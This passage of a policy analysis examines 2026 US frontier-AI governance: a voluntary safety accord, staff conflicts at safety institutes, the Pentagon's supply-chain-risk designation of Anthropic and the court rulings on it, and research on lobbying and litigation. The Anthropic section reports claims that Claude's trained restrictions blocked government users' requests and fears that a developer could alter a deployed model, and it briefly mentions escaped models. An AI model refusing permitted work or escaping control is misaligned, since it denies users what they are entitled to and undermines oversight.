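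The accord leaves compliance checks mostly to the companies. Under the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company is to "partner with" an outside auditor, so it presumably chooses and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may see. Narrow access can weaken even an honest audit, as it did when OpenAI limited what outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could examine. The auditors report to the company's own board, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. It could have given the task to CAISSI, but with $10 million and no permanent director, the centre could hardly audit six of the world's richest companies.

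Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its findings should arrive in early 2027. The voluntary safety pact leaves open the possibility that its commitments will become law. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

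Money may be one reason the terms were so gentle. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. But Trump had opposed new AI rules long before the lunch, and Anthropic, which his administration plainly disliked, received the same terms as OpenAI. The donations may have helped OpenAI in other ways, but one would expect this accord from a president who thinks the companies should police themselves. Most Americans seem to want more than self-policing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken earlier that month, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

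The accord may have an unintended legal effect. In its suit against OpenAI, California accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions. A company that advertises its compliance with the accord while ignoring one of the four layers could face a similar claim, although a commitment as vague as "robust internal controls" is hard to break.

### Moving between companies and government

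AISI could not do its work without people who move between AI companies and government. People who have built or tested frontier models know which safeguards tend to fail and which of a company's answers to doubt, and few of them have spent their careers in government. The United States lost such expertise when it treated Burns's experience as disqualifying and removed him. Officials apparently objected to the particular company he had worked for, since he had also worked at OpenAI.

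One risk to the institutes' independence is that officials may own shares in the companies they test. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and perhaps $900 billion by spring 2026. Shares worth $10,000 at the first valuation would have grown to as much as $2.25 million, before allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued in between. An official who kept such a stake would have had a large personal interest in every test of Claude. CAISI's researchers must file confidential reports on their finances, which lets the government spot a conflict but doesn't remove it.

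Future jobs are harder to deal with, because an official cannot sell them. A "tour of duty" implies that the researcher will leave, quite possibly for a company whose models he or she has tested. One remedy is a waiting period before former officials may join a developer, but it would make recruitment harder. Suppose a researcher could earn $1.5 million a year at a company and earns $200,000 at an institute. A two-year tour costs that person

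2 × ($1.5 million − $200,000) = $2.6 million.

If a one-year ban followed, and the employee spent it in a university job at the same $200,000, the cost would rise to $3.9 million. Many good candidates would probably refuse the job. Governments could pay staff during the waiting period, or limit it to senior officials who decide what to publish.

A simpler safeguard is to keep staff from testing their former employers' models and have someone else repeat the most important results. AISI may have enough staff to do this, but CAISI almost certainly doesn't. Publishing results also helps, because other researchers can notice if an institute is consistently more lenient with one company. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model, which is some evidence that its staff who came from AI companies have not gone easy on their former colleagues, though its unpublished findings could suggest otherwise.

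## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Trump administration acted forcefully against a frontier developer seven months before it settled for voluntary safety promises in the White House accord. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. The dispute reversed the usual roles, because the company wanted limits on how the government used AI and the government rejected them.

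### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which Claude could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

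In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and on the use of AI with data about Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with such data. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

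Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called his concerns "understandable" and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump issued his order, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

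The Pentagon had a serious argument. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology (Thayer, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but not Anthropic's executives. Still, the Pentagon could have avoided Anthropic's limits by buying a different model, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

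### What the designation did to Anthropic's business

Hegseth relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and a 2010 statute about national security systems. Both let him exclude a supplier from certain contracts and subcontracts if he first finds in writing that this is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Pentagon ordered its offices and contractors to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

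Neither statute let Hegseth stop military contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work, and the government's lawyers later admitted that his announcement had no statutory basis. But an illegal order can still frighten customers. Suppose a contractor makes $100 million a year in profit from Pentagon work and saves $2 million a year by using Claude instead of a rival model. It should drop Claude if it sees at least a 3% chance of losing the Pentagon's business, because the expected loss of $3 million exceeds the $2 million saving.

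More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least 20 times the $100 million a year that the Pentagon agreement could have brought in.

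The estimate is Anthropic's own, and no one can test it because a court blocked most of the restrictions within a month. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue was growing in the spring. Officials and contractors were reportedly still using Claude in April, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. The danger grew again in September, when the Pentagon won in the appeals court. Lawyers then advised government contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

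### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, while the company could challenge the other actions before a trial judge in California.

| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Main actions challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law | Designation under the 2018 law |
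| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | Blocked the actions on 26 March | Refused to pause the designation on 8 April |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
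| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years without calling them a security risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public, and the government acted the day after Amodei published his refusal. In its risk memo, the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

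Lin also thought the security argument was a pretext. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk memo, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin found that the 2010 law covers secret sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

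The Northern District of California rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The appeals court was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to pause the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In June the Pentagon reviewed and upheld the designation, Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

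Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's September decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk under the 2018 law. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed using Claude in a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. On free speech, the majority held that Anthropic lost its place because it refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

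The two courts were partly applying different laws. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the judges also disagreed about the same facts. In Lin's account, the dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Some of Claude's refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

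Lin has the better evidence on motive, because the risk memo itself cites Anthropic's public statements. The majority has a stronger argument on the narrower question of whether the Pentagon may stop relying on a model that might refuse an order, although ordinary purchasing rules could have addressed that concern.

Judge Karen Henderson, a Republican appointee like her two colleagues, dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Law & Crime reported that she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements point to a different kind of threat.

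On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of former security officials supported the request. Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case, but the D.C. Circuit has overturned pro-government rulings by its own panels in three major cases since 2018. Morse therefore thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

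### Why the Pentagon did not need better engineers or lawyers

The government's first source of power was its control over what it buys. The Pentagon did not have to prove that Claude was unsafe before asking for different terms, and it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. National security law also let Hegseth extend the exclusion to subcontractors and act before hearing Anthropic's side. Judges tend to defer to the executive on military matters, particularly during a war.

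None of this required much technical knowledge. Michael's four-page memo, the Pentagon's whole technical case, was ready one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version first. The government offered no evidence against this. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The memo's mistake helped Anthropic win in California but was not enough in the D.C. Circuit.

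Outside groups also filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including one for 149 former judges and one for the technology industry's trade associations. The Pentagon had one outside brief, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Anthropic's lobbying and election spending did not protect the company either.

A company that Ireland fines doesn't have to pay until its appeals end, but the Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law took effect at once and stayed in force while Anthropic challenged it. Each month of litigation therefore hurt the company more than the government. In California, however, Anthropic won an injunction after 17 days, and delay then favored the company.

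### Can the same power enforce safety rules?

One reading of the dispute is that governments can coerce frontier developers whenever they want, so weak regulation must be a choice. The speed of the Pentagon's action and the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic in June support this reading. If Hegseth could demand "any lawful use" in every AI contract, he could also demand safety conditions such as outside audits or prompt reports of escaped models. The White House accord asks companies for similar measures but does not make them a condition of selling to the government.

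The dispute may instead show that punishing a supplier is much easier than regulating an industry. Hegseth needed only one company to accept the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI was available. A safety regulator needs every developer to comply, including any that sell nothing to the government. It must also define what makes a model unsafe, test models against that definition and defend it in court.

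The courts' treatment of Hegseth's broadest order favours this second reading. He was no longer acting as a customer when he tried to control what private companies bought for their own use, and his lawyers could not find a law that allowed it. At a July hearing, a government lawyer acknowledged that such a general ban would be closer to regulation than to contracting, according to notes published by Lawfare. The government needs a statute to control how developers treat the public, and Congress has not passed one.

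The Pentagon did not get what it wanted either, because it could exclude Anthropic but could not make the company remove the two limits. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos within weeks of the designation. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, which might have forced Anthropic to comply but would have raised harder legal questions.

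The case is therefore good evidence that the US government could do more with its purchasing power, at least where a developer values the government's business, but weaker evidence that it could enforce a general safety law if it had one. Even a contract that required audits would need officials who could judge the audits, and CAISI is too small to supply many.

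## What studies of lobbying, expertise and litigation find

The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic is well documented partly because it was unusual. Most lobbying, rulemaking and litigation never makes the news, so famous disputes are a poor guide to how often rich companies get their way. Researchers have tried to correct for this by studying dozens or thousands of cases at once. Most of their work covers the United States, which publishes a lot of data, and little of it covers AI.

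### The puzzle of low political spending

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns then cost about $200 million, while hundreds of billions of dollars in government spending and regulatory costs were at stake. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder still found this puzzling three decades later in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts.

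One estimate implies that $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry in 1985 secured subsidies worth more than $5 billion over five years. If contributions bought policy that cheaply, companies should have rushed to give more. Yet 40% of the Fortune 500 companies had no political action committee (PAC), the fund through which a company's managers can jointly donate to candidates, and only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came close to the legal limit of $10,000.

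Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most political giving is a form of participation, more like donating to charity than investing. Individuals gave about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, and their average gift was around $115. They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of how PAC money affects votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, the money had no statistically significant effect or seemed to reduce support for the donor's position.

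They then ran their own test on the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's 0-to-100 rating of each member. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed the rating by more than 30 points. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

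These results are weaker evidence about 2026. Super PACs did not exist until 2010, and Leading the Future got nearly all of its early money from four people, not from gifts averaging $115. Studies of votes also miss the effects of money before a vote, such as keeping a bill in committee or changing a definition.

*Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) reports that organisations spent $3.5 billion on federal lobbying in 2012, about five times what interest groups put into campaigns in a year. But only about a tenth of publicly traded firms lobbied on their own behalf.

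### Nvidia's lobbying bill

The $7.5 million that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying from July to September 2026 can serve as an upper limit for Nvidia alone. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its closest financial quarter, which ended in late October. Even if it had paid the whole $7.5 million, its lobbying would have come to

$7.5 million ÷ $115.8 billion ≈ 0.0065% of revenue,

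or what the company takes in every eight and a half minutes. At the $1.3 million it spent in the spring, the share would be about 0.001%.

Such a small share shows that cost isn't limiting Nvidia's lobbying. The company could spend a hundred times as much without investors noticing, so its managers presumably think another million dollars would achieve little, or that they can get what they want in other ways. Nvidia's chief executive can meet the president in person, and lobbying reports don't include the value of that access.

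The small share of revenue that Nvidia spends on lobbying does not show whether the lobbying is worthwhile. To judge that, one would have to compare the cost with what is at stake in each decision. If a looser export rule were worth $1 billion in profit to Nvidia, spending $7.5 million on lobbying for it would pay off as long as the lobbying raised the rule's chances by more than 0.75 percentage points. But Nvidia might have got the same decision without spending anything.

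### Does the richer side win?

*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes the largest attempt to answer this question, a study of 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington. It drew on more than 300 interviews and background research on over 1,200 organisations. The random choice matters because most earlier studies had picked one or a few issues, often famous ones. The team followed each issue for four years from around 1999. By the end, policy had not changed on 58 issues, had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27.

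*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) reports that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying efforts. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of the issues for which the researchers could compare spending, and the side that gave more to campaigns won on 47%.

Those figures are close to 50%, but with 64 issues in each comparison, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. The result rules out the bigger spender winning 80% of the time, but is consistent with it winning 60% of the time, which would still be a valuable advantage.

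Money had a weak effect partly because rich organisations were often on both sides, and many had poorer allies. Corporations and trade associations account for over 84% of federal lobbying spending, but they frequently lobby against one another. Even a rich side with no organised opponent could lose. Around 2000, telephone companies and nearly 100 other groups tried to abolish a 3% phone-bill tax that dated from the Spanish-American War. The House passed their bill with only two votes against. The Senate never got round to it, and by the next session the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut had gone.

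Leech and colleagues also describe how banks kept losing to credit unions, competing non-profit lenders that had a friendly public image and a federal agency of their own. Across the 98 issues, having allies in government predicted success better than money did. The president's administration actively defended existing policy on 18 issues, and policy changed significantly within two years on only one of them.

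Some of the findings give more reason to worry about corporate power. Business won on nine of the 11 issues where it opposed labour unions, though on only nine of the 16 where it opposed coalitions led by citizen groups. A side defending existing policy did significantly better over the first two years if it had more resources than its opponents. Frontier developers have usually been defending existing policy, because US policy on AI has mostly been to leave it alone.

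Baumgartner and colleagues also stress that existing policy reflects earlier lobbying. Banks that won generous terms 20 years ago need only stop anyone from changing them, so they can lose half their current battles and remain far ahead. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) uses a similar argument to reconcile this research with work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of a few leading interest groups help predict policy. A small established group can be influential even if total spending on the two sides cancels out.

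### Studies that find large returns

Research on single companies' taxes and grants has produced very different results. Raquel Alexander and Susan Scholz studied a 2004 law that let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of just over 5% instead of 35%. According to a public radio report on KIOS about their study, the companies saved about $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying for the law, a 22,000% return.

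That figure assumes that Congress would certainly have rejected the law without the lobbying. If the lobbying raised the law's chance of passing by only one percentage point, each dollar bought an expected 1% of $220, or $2.20, and the return falls from 22,000% to 120%. Studying a law that passed also exaggerates the return, since companies lobby for many tax breaks they never get.

*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) used data on all US firms that publish financial statements. Raising lobbying spending by 1% appeared to lower a firm's effective tax rate the next year by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. For a company with $500 million in profit and a $1 million lobbying budget, an extra $10,000 would save at least $2.5 million in tax. This is hard to believe as a general rule. If it held for larger changes, doubling the budget would nearly eliminate a 35% tax rate,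 and every large company would do it. In an earlier analysis of corporate taxes, firms that spent more were no more likely to get a lower rate.

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) may provide the most careful estimate of how lobbying affects legislation. Kang identified 538 separate energy policies in bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008 and traced each one even when it moved between bills. This avoids the common error of assuming that a policy failed because its original bill did. A solar tax credit, for example, failed as part of an energy bill but became law as part of the bank bailout. Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies.

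Energy companies and associations spent about $608 million on lobbying in those two years, and on average it changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. Kang estimated that a group with no opponents would have to spend at least $3 million to move the chance by 1.2 points. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group, so that shift would be worth

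0.012 × $500 million = $6 million,

twice what it cost. Across all the policies, Kang put the average return at 137% to 152%. Lobbying can therefore be very profitable for a company while hardly changing what Congress does.

These returns depend on the assumption that groups keep spending until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. Kang used a model based on that assumption to infer what each group spent on each policy. If companies lobby out of habit, or because their rivals do, the estimates could be wrong. In a summary for a general audience, Kang (2015) adds that lobbying may affect which policies reach Congress, an effect the study could not measure.

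An average over 538 policies, most of which died in committee, can also conceal a large effect on a few of them. Estimates for the Waxman-Markey climate bill of 2009, one of the most heavily lobbied bills of its time, suggest that lobbying cut its chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points. A frontier AI bill that has reached a final vote is probably more like Waxman-Markey than like the typical energy clause.

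### Why cause is hard to establish

Companies lobby most when they have something to fear or gain. For example, a company might ignore a bill it dislikes that has a 10% chance of passing, but spend $10 million to cut another bill's chance from 60% to 40%. Over many such pairs, the lobbying would stop a third of the opposed bills that would otherwise have passed. But those bills would still pass four times as often as the ones the company ignored, so a simple comparison would suggest that the money was useless or worse.

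Studies can also overstate the effect of lobbying. De Figueiredo and Richter point out that being in a powerful legislator's district may lead an organisation both to win a grant and to lobby more. They also cite research showing that a firm that lobbies one year has a 92% chance of doing so the next. Because lobbying changes so little from year to year, researchers have little chance to see what would happen without it.

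To measure the effect of lobbying, researchers look for something that changes lobbying but has no other connection to the result. In *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, de Figueiredo and Silverman studied universities seeking earmarks, which are grants that Congress directs to a named recipient. They used differences in the overhead rates that universities negotiate with federal agencies. These rates affect how much a university gains from a grant, and so how hard it lobbies, but the legislators who hand out earmarks do not set them. Universities with a senator on the Appropriations Committee got $11 to $17 for each dollar they spent on lobbying, while those with neither a senator nor a representative on the appropriations committees got approximately nothing. Kang objects that the method ignores competition between universities and assumes that universities get no earmarks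 unless they lobby, which would exaggerate the returns.

Another approach is to study the effect of an outside event, such as a senator leaving office. De Figueiredo and Richter describe a study by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, which followed former congressional staff who had become lobbyists. Their revenue fell by 23% when the senator they had worked for left office. This is good evidence that clients pay for connections as well as knowledge, but it does not show that the connections changed any laws.

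Share prices can also mislead. Companies that spend more on lobbying against climate policy earn higher stock market returns, but Leippold, Sautner and Yu think this is probably because investors demand compensation for the risk of holding their shares (*Corporate Climate Lobbying*, 2024). The spending data are flawed too. Cunningham (2025) found that only 68.4% of the tax lobbying reports checked fully complied with the disclosure law, and that larger firms' reports were less likely to comply.

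These studies conflict partly because their methods differ and partly because they measure different things. The 98 issues were mostly public disputes with organised groups on several sides. A tax clause or university grant benefits one recipient, and few people notice it. Lobbying probably works better on provisions like these. The studies are therefore consistent with companies losing the main vote on an AI bill and still winning a late change to one of its definitions.

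### Comments on proposed rules

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, compared almost 1,700 public comments on proposed rules with the changes that agencies made to more than 30 rules between 1994 and 2001. Businesses sent more than half of the comments. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but did not do the same for other commenters.

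This supports the idea that business has an advantage in routine rulemaking. It does not show whether agencies responded to better information, the threat of a lawsuit or the larger number of business comments. Agencies may also have been planning the changes before the comments arrived.

More recent work is less clear. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love interprets as a way to prepare for lawsuits. His results don't necessarily conflict with those of Yackee and Yackee, who measured whether rules moved towards what commenters wanted, while Love measured what happened when an agency cited a comment.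 Businesses could fail with most of their requests and still do better than other commenters.

For their November 2026 study on AI, Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information issued by ten federal agencies. Removing very short comments, duplicates and mass mailings left 2,664. They then used language models to extract every source the comments cited and checked samples by hand.

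Businesses supplied less technical evidence in these comments than most other organisations did, though one might expect them to supply the most if information capture worked through the comments. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. All kinds of organisation commonly cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations, and only ten of the 38 were businesses.

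Tran and colleagues find little support for the view that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their evidence on who cites what is good, but it is a limited test of Wagner's theory because comparing comments of equal length removes part of the advantage of volume. Citations are also a poor measure of what a frontier developer knows. A company that describes the results of its own unpublished safety tests may have nothing to cite, yet may be giving the agency information that nobody else can check.

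The study also treats trade associations separately from businesses, although many associations represent businesses. The associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms did, perhaps because companies leave legal arguments to them. Many of the 40 requests have not led to a binding rule, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence changed a decision.

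### Interviews about capture in AI policy

Some kinds of influence leave no public record, and interviews are one of the few ways to study them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts were mainly concerned that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

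| Channel of industry influence | What it means | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct attempts to persuade officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through funding, jobs or access | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn about the technology | 9 |
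| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to prestigious people and companies | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing how the press covers AI | 7 |

These numbers count how many experts raised a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. An expert may know about lobbying from personal experience but about media capture only from colleagues, and several experts may have had the same incident in mind. Visible channels will come up more often than hidden ones. With only 17 interviews, the difference between ten mentions and nine is too small to be meaningful.

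The interviews are more useful for showing researchers where to look. Agenda-setting came first, and studies of votes and comments miss it because both begin after someone has made a proposal.

### Who wins in court

Researchers have often compared win rates to test Galanter's argument that frequent litigants have an advantage. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, 1987) examined 5,904 cases in 16 state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Stronger parties did only about five percentage points better than weaker ones on average, and governments did better than businesses.

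Raw win rates can mislead because appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review. A party that won most of its trials will mainly be defending those wins on appeal, so it will look successful even if it has no special skill. Later studies therefore use net advantage. If a party wins 40% of the appeals it brings, and its opponents win 25% of the appeals they bring against it, its net advantage is 15 points. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (Songer, Sheehan and Haire, 1999) applied this measure to federal appeals from 1925 to 1988. The US government did best throughout, ahead of businesses, and individuals did worst.

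This pattern doesn't hold in every court. Sheehan, Mishler and Songer (1992) found that the justices' ideology explained US Supreme Court decisions better than the parties' resources did. Haynie (1994) found that individuals did better than businesses and governments in the Supreme Court of the Philippines. A court that chooses its own cases, or that wants public support, may treat weak parties differently from an ordinary appeals court.

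In *The Government Gorilla* (2003), the political scientist Herbert Kritzer argued that governments win in court because they make the rules and because judges are part of the state. Money is a poor explanation, since the richest companies can usually outspend the government. Judges' deference to agencies seems to matter a great deal. In *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, Barnett and Walker (2017) studied 1,558 federal appeals rulings on how agencies had interpreted the law. Judges upheld 71% of the interpretations, and the rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when they applied a doctrine that told them to accept any reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Some of that gap may exist because judges were more likely to apply the doctrine when they already agreed with the agency.

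The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in June 2024. American agencies that write AI rules under old or vague statutes can therefore expect to do worse than the historical averages.

These averages also come mostly from cases unlike a suit against Google or OpenAI. Many of the government's opponents were prisoners, immigrants or people claiming benefits, often with no lawyer or a bad one. Settlements also distort the figures. Both sides have reason to settle when the result is obvious, so the cases that reach a judge tend to be uncertain. A company that settles whenever it is likely to lose will have a good record in court, however good or bad its lawyers are.

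A government's record can look better than it is for a similar reason. Suppose 100 companies break a rule and 20 of them are very rich. The regulator sues the other 80, wins 72 of those cases and leaves the 20 alone because suing them would be too expensive. Its win rate would be 90%, even though legal resources had protected every rich company. To detect this, researchers would need to know which violations an agency had found but not pursued, and agencies rarely publish that. They would also have to record how long each case took and what penalty the company eventually paid, since a regulator can win nearly all of its cases, as Ireland's has against the platforms, and still not have collected the fines.
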